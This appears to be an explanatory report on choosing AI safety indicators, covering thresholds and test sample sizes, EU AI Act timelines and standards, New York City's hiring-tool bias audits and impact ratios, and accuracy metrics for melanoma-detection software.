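# Choosing AI safety indicators that both regulators and engineers accept

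## From a legal requirement to a number

An AI safety indicator is a number that a company or public authority uses as evidence that an AI system is safe, fair or accurate enough for its purpose. It may be an error rate, a score on a set of test questions or the number of accidents per million miles driven. People need such numbers because most rules on AI use general words. A law may require a company to make its system "appropriately" accurate or robust, but the engineers who have to comply want to know which test to run and what result is good enough.

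Regulators and engineers judge the resulting number differently. Regulators answer for harm to the public and must treat competing firms alike, while engineers know how much a small change to a test can alter its result. A number that engineers regard as noise is hard to enforce, and one they find useful may have little to do with the harm the legislature was worried about. Legislators, standards bodies and companies have nonetheless chosen indicators for hiring software, language models and driverless cars, and their experience gives some idea of what both sides will accept.

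### The chain from requirement to decision

Any such indicator is part of a chain with six links. The first is a requirement, which states, usually in general terms, what a law, code, standard or company policy obliges someone to achieve. Someone then chooses a property to measure and a metric for it, which is a defined way of computing a number from observations. The fourth link is a threshold, the value at which a decision or duty changes. Tests or records then provide the evidence for the final link, a decision such as releasing or withdrawing the system.

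The European Commission's page *AI Act* gives exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use of AI. For software that marks essays in a school-leaving exam, the steps from the legal requirement to a number could be as follows, using invented figures.

| Link | In the exam example | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The software must be appropriately accurate | Whether accuracy is the main worry, or equal treatment of pupils who write in a second language |
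| Property | Agreement with experienced examiners | Whether the examiners' marks are the truth or only the best stand-in for it |
| Metric | Share of essays on which the software is more than one grade away from a panel of examiners | Whether one large error is worse than several small ones |
| Threshold | Below 1% | How many badly wrong grades are tolerable, and compared with what |
| Evidence | 300 essays from last year's exam | Which schools and subjects they come from, and who picks them |
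| Decision | Use the software, with human marking on appeal | What happens at 1.2%, and who may grant an exception |

The threshold is the most openly political of these choices. If 200,000 pupils each write one essay, 1% comes to 2,000 pupils with a badly wrong grade. An engineer can calculate that number, but testing can't settle whether it is acceptable. That depends on how often human examiners make errors as large, how easily a pupil can appeal, and what depends on the grade. Choosing the metric also involves a value judgement, though it looks more technical. If the ministry had chosen the average error over all essays, software that is excellent on ordinary essays and wildly wrong on a few unusual ones could score better than software that is mediocre throughout.

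*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a similar path from law to certification and assigns each step to particular institutions. Governments and multilateral organisations write the laws. Standards organisations write the standards and the procedures for testing against them. Academics, researchers and industry supply the tools and metrics, and developers and auditors run certification. Agarwal and Nene argue that laws such as the EU's often don't specify methods, benchmarks or tools, so assessors evaluate systems inconsistently. Some of the missing procedures do exist, such as those in the international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 for assessing how well a machine-learning classifier performs.

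However, none of the five layers is specifically about the threshold, so it is unclear who decides on the 1%. By default it may be whoever drafts the standard or builds the testing tool, and neither has much of a mandate to decide how many pupils may get the wrong grade.

### Metrics, indicators and what they can miss

A metric becomes an indicator when someone uses it as evidence about something it does not measure directly. The error rate on 300 old essays is a metric. It becomes an indicator when the ministry cites it to show that the software is fit to mark next year's candidates. Even if the ministry calculated the error rate correctly, it could still be wrong about how well the software will mark next year. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The 300 essays and the panel's marks would become a benchmark if several vendors ran their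 software on them.

A key performance indicator (KPI) is an indicator that an organisation has chosen to manage by, with an owner and a target. For example, the head of examinations might be responsible for keeping the share of marks that change on appeal below 0.5%. A key risk indicator (KRI) signals rising risk and triggers a planned response when it crosses a threshold. For example, if the software and human spot-checkers disagree on more than 2% of essays in any week, marking goes back to people until someone finds the cause. An audit toolkit is a packaged set of controls, questions, tests and evidence forms for checking an AI system. Someone using one on the exam software would probably compute the error rate and ask for the minutes of the meeting that approved the 1%.

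Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s for tests of traits such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. In the essay example, suppose that good pupils tend to write more and the software scores almost entirely on length. It will agree with the examiners most of the time, so its error rate will look fine, even though it doesn't measure the quality of an argument.

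Pupils who find this out will write longer essays, and the agreement will no longer hold. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the point in 1975 about monetary policy. British officials had found what seemed a stable relation between the stock of money, incomes and interest rates, and hoped to use it to control money growth. After banking reforms in 1971, the money stock grew much faster than their equations predicted. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers rely on it for control. The familiar wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and other writers have since distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. AI rules inevitably face this problem, because a legal threshold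 makes its metric a target on the day it takes effect.

### What regulators and engineers need

Regulators need indicators that connect to harm. EU law defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current law. An error rate covers at most the probability. A wrong grade in a mock exam raises it as much as a wrong grade in the final exam, so someone has to account for severity separately, by weighting errors or setting a stricter threshold where more is at stake.

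Regulators also need to compare one product with another. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that laws should define what behaviour is acceptable, while technical standards specify how a company demonstrates it. They propose a machine-readable label for AI systems, on which every developer would report at least one overall fairness metric and one for subgroups, along with energy use under a stated task, hardware type and measurement protocol. They add that shared metrics would not harmonise legal thresholds. Two countries could read the same label and reach opposite decisions, which seems right, because comparable figures inform a decision that regulators still have to make.

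A regulator also needs verifiability and legal certainty. Verifiability means that someone other than the vendor can check the number. This is hard when parts of a system come from elsewhere. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) lists as an open problem how to confirm facts about, for example, a supplier's training data without direct access to it. Legal certainty, which companies want at least as much as regulators do, means that a company can know in advance what it must show and by when.

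Engineers want a metric that measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity) and is repeatable, so that a second run on an unchanged system gives the same result apart from chance. They also need to be able to afford the test. Marino and Lane cite one estimate that compliance with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates are rough, and the 17% figure dates from 2021, three years before the law was final.

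Engineers also need results that they can act on. Marino and Lane want software that checks a system for compliance and then repairs it. A verdict of "non-compliant" or a single aggregate score isn't enough for this, because neither shows where to begin the repair. A usable finding would identify the faulty dataset and the provision that it breaches. Likewise, a human engineer who gets "1.2%" from an auditor would find the essays more useful. Marino and Lane consider a wrong finding of compliance more serious than a false alarm, since nobody then makes the repair and harm or penalties may follow. But a false alarm also does damage, because it leads to needless changes to a system that was fine.

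Both papers are arguments about what ought to work. Marino and Lane reason from the needs of a repair algorithm, and Wasi and colleagues reason from the differences between national regimes. Interviews with working regulators and engineers would be stronger evidence of what they would ask for, and their order of priority, in particular, could well be different.

The needs of regulators and engineers sometimes conflict. A regulator comparing ten marking products would like to test them all on the same essays, but an engineer whose product marks only chemistry papers will reasonably object that history essays are not a valid test of it. Verification can also limit useful detail. Marino and Lane point out that a company may have good reason to keep parts of its system from an outside auditor or regulator, and an auditor with restricted access may be unable to produce a detailed diagnosis. The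 conflict between one headline number and many detailed ones is milder, because a company can report the total and keep the itemised results, provided the regulator may ask to see them.

### How much evidence a threshold needs

If the software gets none of the 300 essays badly wrong, that is just enough for the ministry to conclude that the true rate of bad errors is below 1%.

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 tests and no failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A threshold of 0.1% requires 3,000 tests without a failure, and a threshold of one in a million requires three million.

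The 1% is the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with the evidence, not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be zero. The rule applies only to runs with no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the ministry would need about 475 essays to support the same claim.

An engineer would notice a different problem, which is that a pass mark of "300 essays, no failures" can reject acceptable software. If software has a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what the threshold allows, its chance of getting through 300 essays without a bad error is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, so it would be rejected nearly four times out of five. A larger test that allows a few failures would fix this, but it costs more. Software that fails at exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts on fresh essays, so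 a rule that sets a threshold without limiting or recording the number of attempts is much weaker than it looks.

People most easily overlook the requirement that the tests be independent. Three hundred essays on one question from one school count as fewer than 300 independent tests, as do 300 rewordings of one chatbot prompt. The tests must also resemble real use. If only 30 of the essays come from pupils who write in a second language, finding no failures puts the upper bound on the failure rate for those pupils at about 10%, whatever it is for the rest. The rule hardly applies when someone is deliberately looking for failures, such as a user trying to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random.

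Testing before release can therefore provide only some of the evidence needed on rare and severe harms, because no ministry will pay a panel to mark three million essays. The rest has to come from post-market monitoring, the planned collection and analysis of data on a system after its sale or first use. Monitoring is also the only way to notice drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that can make earlier test results outdated. A new syllabus, for example, would be enough to cause drift.

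### The EU AI Act in outline

Much of the current work on indicators focuses on the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes its heaviest product duties on high-risk AI systems. According to a guide in the National Law Review, a system can qualify as high-risk either because it is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because it serves one of a list of sensitive uses, including education, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement (Annex III). Under separate rules, all providers of general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it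 and report serious incidents.

A provider, roughly the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, must take a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements. One requirement, in Article 15, is an appropriate level of accuracy. Some assessments need an independent body, but among the Annex III uses this currently applies only to biometric systems, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), so the maker of exam-marking software would assess its own product. A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

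Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into requirements that engineers can test. The European Commission requests a standard from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promises to review the substance of the delivered standard against the Act before publishing the reference in the EU's Official Journal. After publication, a provider that follows the standard gains legal certainty from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

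The standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, and a Council of the European Union paper gives August 2026 as the second deadline. The delay is one reason the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain practices |
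| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI system; Commission power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III, such as hiring or exam scoring |
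| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I, such as AI in medical devices |

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start no later than six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, as the Cuatrecasas law firm note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns that the duties will start then whether or not the standards are ready. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly.

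So far there is one harmonised standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Complying with it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). EN 18286 therefore deals with how a company organises its work. Wasi and colleagues note the same of ISO 27001, the information-security standard that helped companies comply with EU data protection law. It governs processes inside an organisation, whereas rules for AI also have to deal with how the product behaves. A provider can follow EN 18286 fully and still have no officially recognised way to show that an error rate of 1% is low enough.

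The other standards were still in development in October 2026, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It points providers of these models to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The standards bodies' working methods are also in dispute. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in them, according to the headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Until more standards appear, the maker of a high-risk system has to choose its own metric and threshold for accuracy and be ready to defend both.

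## New York City's hiring law: a metric written into the rules

New York City wrote a formula for measuring fairness in hiring into its rules instead of letting companies choose the metric. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and since July 2023 employers who use certain hiring software have had to publish an independent bias audit of it every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

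### The tools and the audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools". These programs use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or make recommendations about people, and they "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening them for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its 2023 rules. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions. An employer who gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight would therefore seem to be outside the law.

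The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Once the audit is more than a year old, the employer has to get a new one or stop using the tool. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

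The Council asked auditors to test for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral procedure screens out one group more than another. DCWP then chose the metric for this test.

### The impact ratio and the missing pass mark

An auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job and the tool selects 200 men and 120 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women, using the categories in which US employers already report on their workforce to the federal government. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with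 the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants.

A ratio of 0.75 would be a warning sign in US employment practice. Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is generally evidence of adverse impact. To reach 80%, eight more women in the example would have to be selected, raising their rate to 32%. But the rule isn't the legal test of discrimination, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) as calling it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer whose tool has a disparate impact can still defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to the National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in 2025, but federal discrimination law still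 covers automated decisions, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows 0.75, or even 0.3, may keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure. DCWP's rules include a sample audit of an imaginary employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". Women have a ratio of 0.82 compared with men, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but when the groups are split by both sex and race, white men have a ratio of 0.47 and Asian women 0.33. DCWP attaches no consequence to these numbers. An employer with a low ratio could still face a lawsuit from candidates or action by the Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's anti-discrimination law, because Local Law 144 limits neither.

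### What the ratio leaves out

The calculation doesn't measure whether "culture fit" is related to job performance. A tool that picked applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1 on a large enough sample. The rules let auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant result. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, and others in which the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

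The ratio also does not measure errors. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, 40 of each are qualified, and the tool selects 40 of each. The impact ratio is 1. But if the tool correctly identifies the qualified men and chooses among the women at random, it will select all 40 qualified men and only about 16 of the 40 qualified women. To detect this, an auditor would need to know who was qualified, and employers rarely learn that about the people they reject.

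The ratio is also less reliable in small samples. If the tool had selected 20 of 50 men and 12 of 40 women, the ratio would again be 0.75, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 500 men and 400 women, it would happen about one time in 500. In another of DCWP's sample audits, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify the omission and still publish the group's numbers. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but Gerchick and colleagues found that it often removed the results for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

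The rules also allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The invented figures below show how pooling can hide a problem.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 360 of 900 (40%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.25 |
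| Pooled | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 370 of 1,000 (37%) | 0.93 |

Employer B can post the 0.93 on its website. Pooling different jobs can have the same effect. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) says a Stanford study reveals how tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Pooling may partly explain that finding.

Another weakness of the metric is its use of the median for scoring tools. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants learns little from the share of each group that scores in the top half, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top tenth. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores.

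Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied left some out. The researchers calculated how much difference the missing people could make. If a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Suppose that in the first example another 100 applicants had not given their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be between 120/500 and 220/500. If the men's rate stayed at 40%, the ratio could be between 0.6 and 1.1.

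On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios for which the researchers could calculate a range might have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. This figure is more realistic, and still large enough to make a reported 0.85 hard to trust when many applicants are missing.

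### How many employers complied

Within a year of the start of enforcement, Wright and colleagues published a study that tried to measure compliance. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant might. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that the students were taking an undergraduate course at Cornell University. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the total, and notices from 13.

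Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may not meet the law's definition. The law requires an audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They may have missed some, because the city keeps no central register and several employers had replaced the old audit with the new one.

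The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, then examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The auditors tested the complaints process by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 when they reviewed the same companies.

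According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, those problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP has not confirmed the 17 potential violations. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits, so the comparison shows how carefully DCWP read audits but doesn't cover employers that published none.

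DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look into why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the recommendations it accepted, because an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to complain.

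Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at DCWP under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The proposed DCWP rules that WilmerHale lists in November 2026 concern hidden fees and AI chatbots, so stricter enforcement of the hiring law is more likely in the near term than a better formula.

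### Why so few audits appeared

The impact ratio's defects explain why the published audits reveal so little much better than they explain why 373 of the 391 employers published none. Some employers may have thought the audit too uninformative to be worth paying for, but that wouldn't exempt them from the law, and calculating the ratio takes little more than a count of applicants and selections in each group.

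The missing audits are more consistent with employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them. Whether a tool counts depends on how much weight the employer gives its output, and usually only the employer knows that. An employer that posts no audit on its website may use no such tool, give the tool's score too little weight to count, or be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" and did not claim to have measured how many employers broke the law.

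Weak enforcement must also have played a part. The law allows a fine of up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of use without an audit could cost nearly $550,000. That would be a serious deterrent if employers expected to pay it, but when Gerchick and colleagues published their study, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

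The metric may still have made employers more inclined to use their discretion. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 brings no penalty under Local Law 144, but it could help a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, and the published audits may come disproportionately from employers with good results. None of the studies can show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many of the employers without audits use a covered tool. Requiring employers to declare every hiring tool and how much weight they give its output would settle much of the question. Gerchick and colleagues propose a similar requirement, to register an audit with the agency before using a covered tool.

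### The case for a simple ratio

The impact ratio still has advantages. An auditor can easily compute it from a spreadsheet without seeing how the tool works, and US employers have long used the same arithmetic for paper tests. A fixed formula also stops a vendor from trying several measures of fairness and reporting the most flattering. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, built software that runs the required tests. Writing it would have been much harder if the law had only asked for tools to be "fair". Their company sells auditing services, yet they too list the impact ratios and the reliability of the data among the law's problems.

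The figures are less comparable than the formula suggests. No impact ratio should exceed 1, because the denominator is always the selection rate of the most selected group. But Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let auditors decide what access to the tool they need, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may exclude certain periods from the data if they disclose it. Still, because the rules prescribe what to publish, Gerchick and colleagues could combine the work of 11 auditors and find these inconsistencies, which would have been very difficult with 44 free-form reports on fairness.

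Adding a pass mark of 0.8 would be harder than it looks. In that study, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, although Wright and colleagues had earlier found 96% of individual ratios above it. Both can be true because each audit contains many ratios. One of DCWP's sample audits has 23, and if each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.96²³, or about 61%. Real ratios are not independent, but requiring every ratio to reach 0.8 would clearly reject many tools because of a handful of applicants. The rule would also be subject to Goodhart's law, since an employer just below 0.8 could pool its data with others or choose a better year.

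A regulator could instead treat a low ratio as grounds for an investigation, once the group is large enough to rule out chance, and ask the employer to show that the tool predicts job performance. The ratio would be more useful to engineers if the employer calculated it separately for each job, using its own applicants and the cut-off it actually applies. The employer already has most of that data.

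## The EU's accuracy requirement and the choice of metric

The EU's AI Act prescribes no formula or pass mark for accuracy, whereas New York's rules prescribe a formula for fairness but no pass mark. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Annex IV requires the provider to list its metrics in its technical documentation, explain why they suit the system, and state the accuracy it expects overall and for relevant groups of people.

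Engineers use "accuracy" to mean the share of all answers that are correct. When the Commission requested standards for the Act, it defined the word more broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task for which its developers designed it, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices that someone has to make to get from this definition to a decision: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles.

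### Accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose 10,000 people have a mole checked and 100 of them have melanoma. The table compares three imaginary programs. One always answers "no". A sensitive program finds 90 of the cancers but also flags 5% of the healthy people, and a strict program finds 70 of the cancers and flags 1% of the healthy people.

| Program | Cancers found | Healthy people flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
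|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99% | none, as it flags nobody | 0% |
| Sensitive | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 94.95% | 90/585, about 15% | 90% |
| Strict | 70 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 98.71% | 70/169, about 41% | 70% |

Precision is the share of flagged people who have cancer, and recall is the share of people with cancer whom the program flags. The program that always answers "no" has the highest accuracy because 99% of the people it sees are healthy, but it is useless because it never finds a cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a real app advertised as 99.8% accurate, and point out that software that never detected a melanoma could score about as well.

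The cited press headline describes the app as accurate "in ruling out cancer", which may refer to another metric, the share of all-clears that are correct. Because the disease is so rare, even the program that always answers "no" scores 99% on this metric, compared with 99.7% for the strict program and 99.9% for the sensitive one.

Choosing between the programs means deciding how bad each kind of error is. A missed melanoma can cost a patient their life, while a false alarm leads to anxiety and an unnecessary appointment. Let *U* be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed cancer. The harm done by each program, counted in false alarms, is then:

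- 100*U* for the program that always answers "no"
- 10*U* + 495 for the sensitive program
- 30*U* + 99 for the strict program

The sensitive program does less harm than the one that always answers "no" if *U* is above 5.5. It does less harm than the strict program only if *U* is above 19.8, because it finds 20 more cancers but raises 396 more false alarms. Ordinary accuracy sets *U* at 1, counting a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm, which is why it favours the program that always answers "no". Testing can measure every figure in these calculations except *U*.

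Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that using such a factor at all is a value judgement, because it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. Some ethicists reject that assumption. But a hospital that buys one of these programs makes that trade-off even if nobody has written down a value for *U*. Choosing the strict program over the sensitive one means accepting 20 more missed cancers to avoid 396 false alarms.

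### When a combined score hides the trade-off

Many developers combine several metrics into one score. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.26 for the sensitive program and 0.52 for the strict one. Balanced accuracy, another common score, is the average of the share of people with cancer whom the program flags and the share of healthy people whom it clears. The sensitive program scores higher on this measure, with 92.5% compared to 84.5% for the strict one.

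Both scores are respectable, and a provider could cite either to justify its favourite program, but neither makes the value judgement visible. Balanced accuracy gives the 100 people with cancer as much total weight as the 9,900 healthy people, so it treats one missed cancer as equal to 99 false alarms. In a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has melanoma, the same formula would treat a missed cancer as equal to only nine false alarms, even though it is no less harmful there and nobody decided that it should count for less.

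An engineer can adjust the F-score to put more weight on recall, but the adjustment is non-linear, so an auditor would struggle to work out how the developer had weighed the errors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a simple weighted sum would be easier to check, and that reporting each metric separately is the most transparent option. With separate reporting, the provider still makes a value judgement when it sets the threshold for each metric. Annex IV explicitly requires a breakdown of accuracy by groups of people but does not mention a breakdown by type of error, which is at least as important for melanoma software.

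### What the test data can distort

Most tests of this kind count an error when the program disagrees with a human expert's label for the image. If the experts missed some early melanomas, the test will count a program as correct when it misses the same ones.

Precision also depends on the mix of cases in the test data. Suppose the developer of the sensitive program tests it on 5,000 images of melanoma and 5,000 of harmless moles, perhaps because recall is easier to measure with plenty of cancers. The program still finds 90% of the cancers and flags 5% of the harmless moles, but its precision is now 4,500/4,750, or 95%. Among the general population it would be 15%. The 95% is calculated correctly and a provider could put it in its documentation, so an authority that reads a precision figure has to know how common the disease was in the test data.

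Even a test on 10,000 people gives an imprecise estimate of recall, because recall depends only on the 100 who have cancer. If the program finds 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 82% to 95%. If ten of the 100 have dark skin and the program finds nine of their cancers, the interval for that group runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

Developers usually try to make test data representative through stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of, for example, men and women the same in the training and test sets. Stratifying becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set can contain the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but hardly any Black women, so poor performance on them would go unnoticed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add two less obvious problems. Images from different cameras may differ in ways that affect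 the program, and images of the same patient may end up in both the training and test data. Splitting by patient gives a better idea of how the program will do on new patients, but it makes the other proportions harder to control.

Many engineers estimate the uncertainty in a score by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets at random from the existing one and seeing how much the score varies. This is easy to do and useful, but it provides no information about patients who were never in the data.

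### Who sets the threshold

A provider that sets a threshold by comparing its program with human experts has to choose which experts, such as the average dermatologist or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the program's role. If it replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, it should do better than dermatologists do. If it supplements visits to a general practitioner, or only decides who sees a specialist first, a lower level may be enough. A completely new procedure may have nothing to be compared with, in which case someone has to decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

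The provider must also decide how to handle uncertainty. If the provider requires a recall of at least 85%, the sensitive program passes on its measured 90%, but it fails if the whole confidence interval must lie above the threshold. The stricter rule is safer but, as with the exam essays, requires a much larger test.

The Act's broad definition of accuracy excludes the program that always answers "no", since it can't perform the task. Article 15 doesn't specify which of the other two to choose. The provider makes that choice first, and for most uses listed in Annex III it also assesses its own decision, but melanoma software would probably count as a medical device and need an independent assessment. After the sale, a national market surveillance authority can disagree and impose a fine. It would have to argue from the program's purpose, its risks and the state of the art, because the Act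 gives no number.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so no court or authority has had to make that argument. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reason from the text of the Act and from published research on melanoma software. They leave aside the EU's medical-device law, which may well narrow the choices in their example. Their analysis is therefore most useful for the many Annex III systems that no comparable product law covers.

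### The accuracy standard has moved

Some of the missing detail was supposed to come from prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected it to cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document, but not to specify which errors matter most or what level of accuracy is good enough.

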